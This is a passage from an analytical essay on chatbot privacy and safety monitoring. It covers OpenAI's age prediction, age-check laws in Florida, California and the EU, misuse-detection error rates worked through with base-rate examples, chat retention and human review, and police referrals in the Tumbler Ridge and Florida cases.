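They do credit inference with some advantages. Users don't have to do anything. An older friend can show an ID on a teenager's behalf, but cannot easily supply a different account history. Unlike a document check at registration, inference can also continue after sign-up, so a provider may notice when a child takes over an adult's account.

Lueks and colleagues call age inference very invasive. They warn that it makes surveillance seem normal and gives companies an excuse to keep more data, since more data probably improves the predictions. Age inference also works poorly on new accounts, which have little history to analyse. A teenager could exploit this by repeatedly opening short-lived accounts, although OpenAI's cautious default should make that less rewarding.

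The public seems to dislike age inference more than most alternatives. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2024 Australian study in which about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that guesses their age by tracking their online activity. About 38% were comfortable with a face scan or voice print, and two-thirds with showing an official ID card. Teenagers also called covert monitoring invasive.

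These answers probably overstate how much people object to what OpenAI does. "Tracking online activity" may suggest a company that follows people across the web, whereas OpenAI describes using signals from ChatGPT accounts. People are also less comfortable with ID cards than the answers suggest. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle but only 37% were willing to prove their own age for social media. People who reject inference in a survey may still choose it over uploading a passport.

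Lueks and colleagues find the hostility to inference somewhat remarkable, since platforms usually reserve the right to profile users for advertising anyway. But one kind of profiling does not justify another, even if a provider could argue that age inference adds little because it already holds the data. A person may have tolerated profiling for advertising only because it did not affect the service they received.

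Lueks and colleagues recommend, in order of preference, parental controls on the child's device, age checks that run entirely on the device, and cryptographic proofs of age that reveal nothing else about the user. Their ranking does not include inference. They accept that a provider that infers age itself may avoid the added risk of sending data to an outside age-checking service, and they report other experts' suggestion that inference could prompt a more precise check. OpenAI's system follows that suggestion only in part, because it restricts the account first and leaves the adult to arrange the check.

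### What an adult can do about it

An adult on ChatGPT can let OpenAI continue to predict their age, accept the teen service if the model flags them, or give identity evidence to Persona. Only giving identity evidence clearly ends the profiling. Accepting the teen service probably doesn't, since OpenAI says it will move an account back to the adult service if it determines that the user is an adult.

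OpenAI presents verification as the way to opt out of age prediction. However, not every account has access to verification, and the option does not appear in the Age setting of accounts that OpenAI already identifies as adult. The clearest way to opt out is therefore available to adults whom the model misclassified. Adults whom it classified correctly may only be able to email an objection, and the help page does not promise that OpenAI will stop predicting their age if they do.

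Verification creates its own privacy risks. An identity document contains much more than an age, and a leaked face image is hard to replace. Persona's seven-day limit reduces this risk, as does keeping the images from OpenAI. But users have to trust both companies to follow these rules, since they cannot inspect either system. Some people also have no suitable document. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults lack a driver's licence or similar photo ID.

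A selfie check requires no document, but it adds another uncertain estimate of the user's age. Lueks and colleagues cite tests by the American standards institute NIST in which even the best facial age algorithms of 2024 were wrong by three to five years on average for teenagers. A 19-year-old whom the behavioural model has wrongly classed as a minor might therefore fail the selfie check too. A 17-year-old who looks older might pass it, and OpenAI would then stop predicting their age, so the behavioural model could not correct the mistake.

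The same problem arises when a parent verifies an account and later lets a child use it. Continued prediction might detect the new user, but OpenAI has promised to stop predicting age on verified accounts. Adults who prove their age gain real privacy in return, but OpenAI loses one of the main advantages of age inference.

### Legal pressure for age checks

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state wants civil penalties and an order to stop the company collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". When Florida sued, OpenAI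 had been rolling out age prediction, which moves suspected minors to a different service, for more than four months. The allegation may be fair if it means new users do not have to prove their age, but it goes too far if "gatekeeping" includes age prediction.

An order of this kind could increase data collection, because a company must know which users are under 13 before it can stop collecting their data. Lueks and colleagues describe the same circular problem in European law, where an age-checking service may need to know a child's age before it can decide whether to ask the parents for consent. OpenAI describes a model that estimates whether users are under 18. To meet Florida's demand by inferring age, the company would have to distinguish 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, which is likely to be harder and to need more data.

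California's method relies much less on behaviour. Its Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes. When a family sets up a phone, tablet or laptop, the device will prompt the parents to enter the child's age. The manufacturer then places the user in one of four age brackets and passes the bracket to apps. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* reports that the law requires no photo ID and that OpenAI supported it. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that the law treats a developer who receives an age bracket as knowing the user's age range.

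SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, applies this approach to companion chatbots. The committee's analysis defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with several exemptions. The statute's short title is "Adam's Law", and the analysis recounts the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. Legislators therefore probably had general-purpose chatbots in mind as well as dedicated companions.

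The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine age from the device signal, with another state-law age determination as a fallback, or apply the protections for children to everyone. Those protections include limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. An operator that chose the second option could lift these limits only for users it actually knew to be adults. Few companies are likely to impose these limits on paying customers, so most will probably check ages. Britain's code on children's data offers a similar choice between treating all users as children and reliably distinguishing children from adults.

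SB 1119 does not prohibit inferring age from behaviour, and a provider might still want to do so to identify children using a device that a parent set up as the parent's own. From July 2027, operators that admit children must publish a high-level description of how they identify users who are likely to be children. But the penalties may encourage operators to flag too many people. They face up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, while the statute sets no penalty for restricting an adult by mistake. In the threshold formula, the statute raises C_m without changing C_a.

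European law is more cautious about collecting data for age checks. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy and safety. Under Article 28(3), platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor in order to meet this duty. This limits what regulators can demand under Article 28, but it does not forbid a platform to collect more data on its own initiative. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, platforms may process only what is strictly necessary and should choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods.

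Article 28 also binds only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition well. Public features such as shared chats come closer, so a provider's status may depend on the feature. The EU's general data protection law applies either way, and it requires companies to limit what data they process and what they use it for.

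### Judging the flow

Several information flows can tell a chatbot provider a user's age, and they differ in more than accuracy.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | The provider's own records | The provider's age model | Whoever uses the account | Hours, topics and account history, which yield an age category | Automatic and repeated, without asking the user |
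| Identity check | The user | Persona | The person who takes the selfie or owns the document | A face image, an identity document or both | The user's decision, in return for the adult service |
| Result of the check | Persona | OpenAI | The same person | A date of birth or an age estimate | To set the account's age category |
| Device signal | The operating system or app store | The app's developer | The person named when the device was set up | One of four age brackets | Legal duty |

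A familiar norm for age checks comes from bars, where a bartender asks a young-looking customer for ID. The customer knows about the check, it concerns one purchase, and the bartender will probably soon forget the date of birth. Persona's check is similar, except that it involves an outside company and the data is stored for days. Age prediction departs much further from the norm, because the provider repeats the check without asking and uses records that the user created for other reasons.

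OpenAI could make a more favourable comparison, to the way people judge each other's ages all the time without asking. A librarian who guesses that a visitor is 12 and suggests suitable books wrongs nobody, and a chatbot does much the same when it adapts its answer because the user has just mentioned their eighth-grade homework. But the comparison fails when the provider computes an age label from months of records and applies it to unrelated chats. A librarian who logged each visitor's hours and subjects to estimate their age would be breaking a norm of the profession.

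It is also uncertain whose age the system is predicting. OpenAI predicts the age of an account's user, but a mother and her son may share one account. The system could then restrict her because of his questions, or expose him to adult material because of hers.

Age prediction therefore looks like a violation at the first step of Nissenbaum's test and needs a justification at the second. Children's safety is a strong justification, and the harm to an adult mistaken for a teenager is small if the teen service is usable and an appeal takes a few minutes. The case is strongest for predictions based on log-in times and account age. Using conversation topics is harder to justify, because people may avoid subjects they think will count against them, including some on which a teenager needs help. OpenAI could strengthen its case by letting every adult verify their age and opt out, publishing both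 error rates, and using the age label for nothing else. Device signals will be available from January 2027. If they are reliable, providers will find it harder to defend inferring age from what people write, because a single age bracket would serve the same purpose for most users.

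## How does misuse detection work, and how often is it wrong?

Misuse detection searches accounts for the few people who plan violence, run scams or share images of child abuse, whereas age prediction sorts the same accounts into two large groups. Because such people are rare, even an accurate system can flag many more innocent people than guilty ones, and a stranger may then read the chats of those flagged.

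### From an automated check to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the automated tools the company uses to look for users who may be planning violence. The tools examine what users write and how they behave. Hash matching compares an uploaded file with a list of known illegal files. A blocklist contains forbidden items, such as particular web addresses. Classifiers score content for types of harm, such as harassment or violence. Reasoning models, which work through a question in steps before answering, can assess a longer passage and the user's probable meaning.

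OpenAI doesn't explain the order in which these tools run or how it combines their results. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic instructs or trains each one to detect a specific type of violation, and several can monitor a conversation as it happens.

When OpenAI's tools flag a chat or an account, trained reviewers look at the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They do this because automated tools can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent. Reviewers may dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI bans the user, and may also close that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Users can appeal against a ban. If the case suggests serious real-world harm,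 reviewers escalate it to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI reports some of these cases to the police.

The angry 2 a.m. message about a colleague would pass the first two tools, since it contains no file and no forbidden link. A classifier for violence might well flag it. A reasoning model could detect that the user describes a humiliation and mentions no plan. If the message stayed flagged, a reviewer would decide whether the user was just venting. This review is the stage most likely to clear the user, but it also exposes them most, because the reviewer would read the rest of the conversation and perhaps chats from other nights.

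It is unclear how many flags a person examines. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that trained staff assess flagged chats, but a week later its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) stated only that its team "may review" them. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that counts each account's violations and sends warnings, but said the violations behind a closed account typically came from manual review.

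Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software probably makes most of these decisions. The total is a poor measure of dangerous use, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported locations (*Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*).

### Matching an image and interpreting a conversation

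A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The provider computes one for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. If the codes match, the provider learns that the user has uploaded a particular illegal image. Otherwise, it learns only that the image didn't match. The software doesn't have to interpret the image, because somebody has already judged the original. Hashes that also match resized copies can wrongly match two different pictures, but this is rare.

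Unlike matching against known images, an image classifier has to interpret what a picture shows. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 states that the company uses both methods to check all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services, with classifiers from Thorn, a non-profit that develops tools against child sexual abuse. When a classifier flags something, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. A stranger could therefore see a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath, even if it matches no known image. The argument for accepting this risk is that classifiers can find images nobody has catalogued, which may show a child who is still being abused.

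Hash matching, the less intrusive method, produced 12,614 (84%) of the 15,079 child abuse reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. A classifier for new images produced 2,018 (13%), and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. The remaining 254 reports are unexplained.

Interpreting a conversation is even more intrusive. A novelist, a frightened ex-partner and a would-be attacker may all ask how long a stab wound takes to kill, and software has to examine what else they have written to tell them apart. It infers their intentions, and there is no catalogue of confirmed cases to check those inferences against.

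Hash matching and conversation classifiers both check everyone, without prior suspicion. A critic who objects to mass screening itself will also object to hash matching, even though it reveals very little about innocent people.

Providers also have less choice about abuse images than about conversations. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review, even for business customers whose other content it promises not to retain.

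### What the child-abuse reports show

American providers send these reports to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. OpenAI now sends far more reports than it used to. The 2024 figures come from TechStory, the 2025 figures from OpenAI's child safety report, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

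| Period | OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Changes in detection and reporting may account for part of the 79-fold rise in the first year, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much abuse on ChatGPT increased. OpenAI announced its partnership with Thorn in April 2024, so for much of the first period it may have been scanning fewer uploads or using weaker tools. It also seems to have changed how it files reports, since a report covered 3.4 pieces of content on average in early 2024 and about one a year later. The 69% rise from 2025 to 2026 is probably a better measure of actual behaviour, but growth in users and in image uploads could account for much of it.

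The number of reports also doesn't equal the number of offenders or victims. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and its count includes the supplements it sends when it has more information about a serious case. One widely shared image can lead to many reports about different accounts.

Each report shows that OpenAI identified apparent abuse material, or a danger to a child, in connection with an account. It may include the content itself and information about the user and the child. It doesn't prove who was using the account, whether that person knew what the file contained, or whether a court would convict them. It also may not show what part AI played. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counted more than 133,000 reports in its 2025 data that had some link to generative AI but too little information to show how anyone had used it.

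The reports still matter, because even one about an old image may lead police to someone who is abusing a child now. But the totals can't show how often that happens. They also can't justify reading conversations for signs of other crimes, because most of Anthropic's reports, and perhaps most of OpenAI's, depend on a much narrower kind of check.

### Why providers look across chats and accounts

Some misuse is impossible to recognise in a single message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence operation, a covert attempt to sway public opinion. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Sometimes the user asked for a batch of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. One such comment might be an ordinary political opinion.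 An investigator can recognise the deception only by seeing the batch together with the accounts that posted it.

In a case OpenAI named "Date Bait", a group that very likely operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. It used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and analyse accounts. Many honest businesses do these tasks too, but the group also asked for daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the group's estimate of how much money it could extract from that person at the end of the scam.

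Investigators also use data about users' behaviour. OpenAI connected another small set of accounts with mainland China partly because the users wrote in simplified Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours, although they claimed in their emails to be from a company in Hong Kong. Millions of harmless users also fit this pattern, so it became evidence only in combination with the users' requests, which included information about American officials and the locations of federal buildings.

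Detecting hacking can also require comparing many interactions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which covers cyber operations, describes focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* points out that espionage and data extortion campaigns may become visible only when its classifiers can compare many requests. This is one reason Anthropic gives for storing the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had an agreement that it would store nothing.

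Looking for patterns therefore reduces privacy in a way that checking single messages does not. A provider can delete a single message after checking it, but to find a pattern it has to keep messages that look harmless, since it can't know in advance which will matter. It also has to decide which accounts belong together, and an innocent person who shares a device or an office network with a scammer could be grouped with the scammer by mistake.

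OpenAI's threat reports are good evidence that linking accounts can expose organised misuse, but weaker evidence of how much harm this prevents. For the two scams it describes, OpenAI acknowledges that it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and could not verify how many victims they had or how much they earned. The published cases are also all successes, so they don't show how many clusters of accounts investigators examined and found to be harmless.

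The reports also show how much investigators see of other people's lives. One of the scammers' status reports identified each victim. OpenAI redacted it before publication, but its investigators had access to the original. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) similarly draws on internal work reports that members of an influence operation had asked ChatGPT to edit. Few people will mind that investigators read a propagandist's work reports, but the scam victims did not choose to share their details with a chatbot.

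### How long flagged chats last, and who can read them

A flag affects who sees a conversation and how long the provider keeps it. The three providers below have different rules for their consumer services.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Removed within 30 days of deletion | May stay longer if OpenAI bans the content or the account, with no fixed limit | Authorised staff and outside contractors, for abuse investigations, support, legal matters or model improvement |
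| Anthropic (Claude) | Removed within 30 days of deletion | Flagged chats up to two years, safety scores up to seven | Human reviewers |
| Google (Gemini) | Deleted after 18 months by default, or kept for 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Reviewed chats up to three years | Google's reviewers and trained contractors |

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains the company's rule for banned content and accounts, which is the hardest of the three to assess because it has no time limit. OpenAI records every access to user content and requires those who read it to have privacy training. Users can opt out of review for model improvement but not for abuse.

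Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets definite retention limits, but they depend on the automated flag. It mentions no shorter period for a chat that a reviewer has cleared, so a wrongly flagged chat may be kept as long as a correctly flagged one. Anthropic can also keep the classifier's numerical safety scores five years longer than the chat itself. During that time, someone could see that the user once scored highly for violence but couldn't reread the conversation to check whether the score was fair.

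To protect users, Google disconnects chats from their accounts before contractors receive them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). This helps when reviewers only have to judge whether an answer was harmful. It works less well when they are looking for dangerous people, because a chat may name its author anyway, and anyone trying to stop an attack needs to know whose chat it is. If a user turns off saved activity, people won't review future chats to improve Google's products unless the user sends feedback, but they may still review them to protect Google, its users and the public.

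Using a private mode doesn't stop safety monitoring at OpenAI either. The company may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic has published stricter access rules for the business customers who now have to accept 30-day storage. By default, none of its employees can read these customers' conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. There is no obvious reason a person who writes to Claude about a divorce should have weaker guarantees than a company that uses it to write software.

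*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in its interface. Because the comparison was based on public documents and screens, it doesn't show how often people read conversations.

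Christakis recommends that providers, where feasible, notify users when escalating their conversations for human review. A notice could warn somebody who really is planning an attack. A provider could avoid this by waiting until the review is over and notifying only the people whose flags it has dismissed. Some of them would be upset to learn that a stranger had read their chats, but at present they can't object at all.

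### A billion users and a thousand threats

To illustrate how many innocent people a good system would flag, suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its classifier catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are assumed, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not state the real ones in their descriptions of these systems.

The calculation works as it did for age prediction, but real threats are far rarer than minors:

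- real threats flagged = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900
- innocent people flagged = 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000
- share of flags that are correct = 900 / (900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.09%

Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is a real threat, although the classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent users.

Human review greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers kept 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, they would escalate 810 real threats and about 10,000 innocent people. About 7.5% of escalations would be correct, more than 80 times the rate for the classifier alone, but reviewers would still escalate about 12 innocent people for every real threat. The classifier would also miss 100 real threats and the reviewers would dismiss another 90, for a total of 190 missed.

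Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most. In the last row, stricter reviewers change both of their rates.

| Assumption changed | Innocent people flagged | Real threats escalated | Innocent people escalated | Escalations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% | 100,000 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 real threats | 1,000,000 | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |
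| Reviewers keep 5% of false cases | 1,000,000 | 810 | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| Reviewers keep 70% of real cases and 0.1% of false ones | 1,000,000 | 630 | 1,000 | 39% |

Cutting the classifier's false positives by 90% greatly reduces escalations and spares 900,000 people from having a reviewer read their chats. Stricter reviewers reduce escalations nearly as much, but they miss 180 more real threats and still have to read the chats of a million innocent people.

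The starting assumptions may well be optimistic. The 0.1% is a rate per person, while a classifier may check every message. If each user sent 1,000 messages and errors were random, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in a million to stay within that rate. Real errors cluster, since a crime writer may trigger the same classifier every day, so the allowable error rate per message could be somewhat higher. Reviewers may also do worse than the example assumes, because the innocent people they review are those whose messages look most alarming.

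At five minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 40 people. A company could afford that, but it could be tempted to spend less time on each case, and hurried reviewers would probably dismiss more real threats or escalate more innocent people.

False positives are a much smaller problem for other kinds of misuse. Hash matching produces very few of them, and a reviewer can confirm that a user uploaded a known abuse image. Scammers are probably far more common than people planning a massacre, and a long series of messages to victims is stronger evidence than one violent remark. An accuracy estimate for one type of misuse is therefore not evidence that detection works for another.

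Looking for threats can be worthwhile even if the success rate is low. Doctors accept many false alarms in cancer screening because a second test can clear most patients. Likewise, 12 unnecessary investigations might be justified to prevent one killing if each meant only that a trained reviewer, bound by confidentiality, read a few pages. They would be much harder to justify if each meant sending armed officers to somebody's home.

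### What providers publish about their errors

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states in its public descriptions of safety monitoring how often it wrongly flags someone as a possible attacker. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error but gives no error rate there. It does mention that a new version of the company's moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by the "area under precision recall curve".

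Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system catches. The area under the curve summarises how well a model does on both as the provider changes the threshold for flagging. OpenAI did not give the starting point for the 42% improvement, so it could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.5 to 0.71. The model also moderated custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish, which is a different task from finding attackers in private chats.

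Test results can mislead even when a company publishes them in full, because precision depends on how common real threats are. The classifier in the example would achieve 99.9% precision on a test in which half the examples were real threats, but only 0.09% among a billion users.

For comparison, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. Publishing any figure is better than publishing none, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. In the example, a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9999% of users correctly and miss every threat.

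Appeals give a rough indication of errors. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 of 36,000, or about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rise could mean that Anthropic now makes more mistakes or that it corrects them more readily. Many people who lose an account unfairly may not appeal, so the share of all bans overturned (0.4% in the first half of 2026) isn't the error rate. People who were flagged but then cleared by a reviewer have no ban to appeal and may never learn of the review.

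European rules may bring better figures. According to Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, the EU's reporting template now includes precision and recall for automated detection. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* contains no error rate and refers readers to separate data files that follow the template. Files in this format group moderation by category of content, so even complete figures might not show how often suspicions of planned violence prove correct.

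In August 2026 the EU also placed ChatGPT under its stricter rules for services with more than 45 million monthly EU users, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Those rules include independent audits, which could test a provider's accuracy claims without making users' chats public.

Missed threats will be hard to measure under any rules. In the example, the classifier misses 100 threats among nearly a billion unflagged users. An auditor would have to read the chats of about ten million of them to expect to find one, which would be a far greater intrusion than the monitoring itself. Providers can study attacks that later became public, or test their classifiers on invented conversations, but neither gives a reliable miss rate for real users.

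False positives are much easier to count than missed misuse. A provider that sends flags to reviewers can record how many they dismiss, how many they escalate, and how many escalations an investigation later supports. It could publish these totals separately for violence, scams and child abuse without revealing anything about individual users.

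## When should a provider tell the police or a family?

After reviewers read a worrying chat, the provider must decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. That decision turned out differently in two cases that became public in 2026. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada without telling the police, and the user later killed eight people. In Florida, deputies arrested a woman over messages she typed to Claude, and according to the arrest report, the tip came from Anthropic.

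### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, several of the people who reviewed the chats were alarmed enough to urge OpenAI's leaders to alert local officials. The leaders decided not to, and the company closed the account instead. The user then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

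On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the flag, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, wounded more than two dozen other people, and killed herself. The public learned about the flagged account some weeks later. In late April, Sam Altman apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Seven lawsuits from victims' families became public a few days later.

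On 28 April, the day before the lawsuits became public, OpenAI said in a post that it notifies the police when a user's conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The post did not mention Tumbler Ridge or state when OpenAI adopted the flexible criteria, so it is unclear which rules its leaders applied in June 2025.

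Flexible criteria would probably help with an account like this one. Harrison Dupré mentions only descriptions of violence in the flagged chats. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, but some or all of that planning could have happened on the second account.

The word "imminent" is harder to reconcile with the case. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it might have concluded that it was not imminent. The flexible criteria don't solve this, because OpenAI relaxed what a user has to reveal but still requires that the violence be close. Yet Altman's apology implies that the company should have reported the account. Either OpenAI now reads "imminent" loosely, or its published test would still exclude this case.

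Waiting until an attack is imminent can leave no time to act. Harrison Dupré describes the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In his final message before the shooting, the man asked ChatGPT how to switch off the safety on his gun. No human reviewer could realistically have stopped him at that point. His earlier questions, such as whether a shooting at the university would make the news, gave more warning but were more ambiguous.

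The Canadian case also shows that a ban alone achieves little. It doesn't make the person less dangerous, and the provider can no longer monitor them unless it recognises their next account. Harrison Dupré adds that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged users to open new accounts after a deactivation. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to investigate, but they might have found nothing they could act on.

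### The Florida arrest

Almost everything known about the Florida case comes from the police. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the times of the messages in the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right then. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

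According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, and human reviewers judged them serious and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. The authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. The sheriff told a local news station that the woman said she used Claude like a "diary".

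Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on 5 October. It has confirmed only its general policy. It normally gives user information to governments only under valid legal process, but makes an exception if it believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death and that immediate disclosure may prevent it. The events in the arrest report fit that exception, but this doesn't prove Anthropic relied on it. It is also unclear from the police account how many of her other chats the reviewers read, or whether they considered that she might not be serious.

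The Florida woman's conversation with Claude was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware story linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

If the woman thought of Claude as a diary, the referral broke the norm she was relying on. People write things in diaries that they would never say to anyone, and a diary entry that nobody else reads doesn't frighten its target. According to the police, the first people to read her words were employees checking for danger, so a court may have to decide whether words typed to a chatbot in this way are legally a threat. But a diary is a poor comparison, because Claude replies and its provider reserves the right to read what users write. Christakis found that few chatbots mention this right in their interface, so most users could easily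 miss it.

### Two opposite errors

OpenAI missed a real threat. A provider can also make the opposite error and report somebody who would never have hurt anyone. That person could be arrested, charged with a felony and named in the national press, as the woman in the Florida case was. Her case doesn't show that Anthropic made this error. She may have been venting or about to attack, and the arrest removed the chance to find out. This kind of error is harder to confirm than a missed attacker, which eventually becomes public, because even the police may never be sure that the person reported was harmless.

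This difference puts more pressure on providers to report users than to hold back. The families at Tumbler Ridge can sue over eight deaths. Someone the police questioned and released would find it harder to prove harm, and may not want to draw attention to the episode.

The choice resembles the one about age labels, except that a report may fail to prevent the attack. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, C_m the harm of the attack, C_w the harm of reporting a harmless person, and e the chance that a report prevents the attack. Reporting does more good than harm when:

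p > C_w / (C_w + e·C_m)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, and a report prevents one attack in ten. The provider should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking, even though 99 in 100 people at that level of risk are harmless. So the case for reporting on weak evidence can be strong, and a high share of wrongful reports doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless.

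But this result depends heavily on C_w, which the police control more than the provider does. A doorstep conversation might do little harm, while an armed raid could kill somebody. C_w should also include the effect on other users. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in chatbots because they read about an arrest, providers lose the chance to direct them to help, and reviewers lose some of the warnings they depend on.

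The two cases also cast doubt on the idea that explicit threats are the dangerous ones. The Florida messages allegedly included a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably meet even strict criteria. But the user allegedly threatened to act "right now", and she was still typing to Claude 20 hours later. Judging by public reports, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages were less explicit, but the shooter was far more dangerous. If OpenAI loosens its criteria to catch people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, its reviewers will also have to assess more messages from crime writers and people with disturbing thoughts they will never act on.

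The angry user who wrote at 2 a.m. that they would like to see a colleague get hurt is a borderline case. They didn't say how or when it would happen, so under a strict test the company would not share the message with anyone outside. Under a flexible test, the decision would depend on how the reviewer interpreted the rest of the conversation.

### What the count of referrals leaves out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is slightly more than two a day. The count evidently excludes most reports of child abuse images, which are far more numerous.

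OpenAI did not break down its law enforcement referrals by place or outcome. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that there is no baseline, because the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much its behaviour changed after Tumbler Ridge. A rise could have several causes, including looser criteria, better detection or more users.

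The most important omission is the number of wrongful reports. Attackers are so rare among users that even careful reviewers may report many harmless people, and the total of 200 would be the same whether 20 or 180 of those reported were dangerous. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. Successful cases show that referrals can help, but a company would naturally choose its best ones.

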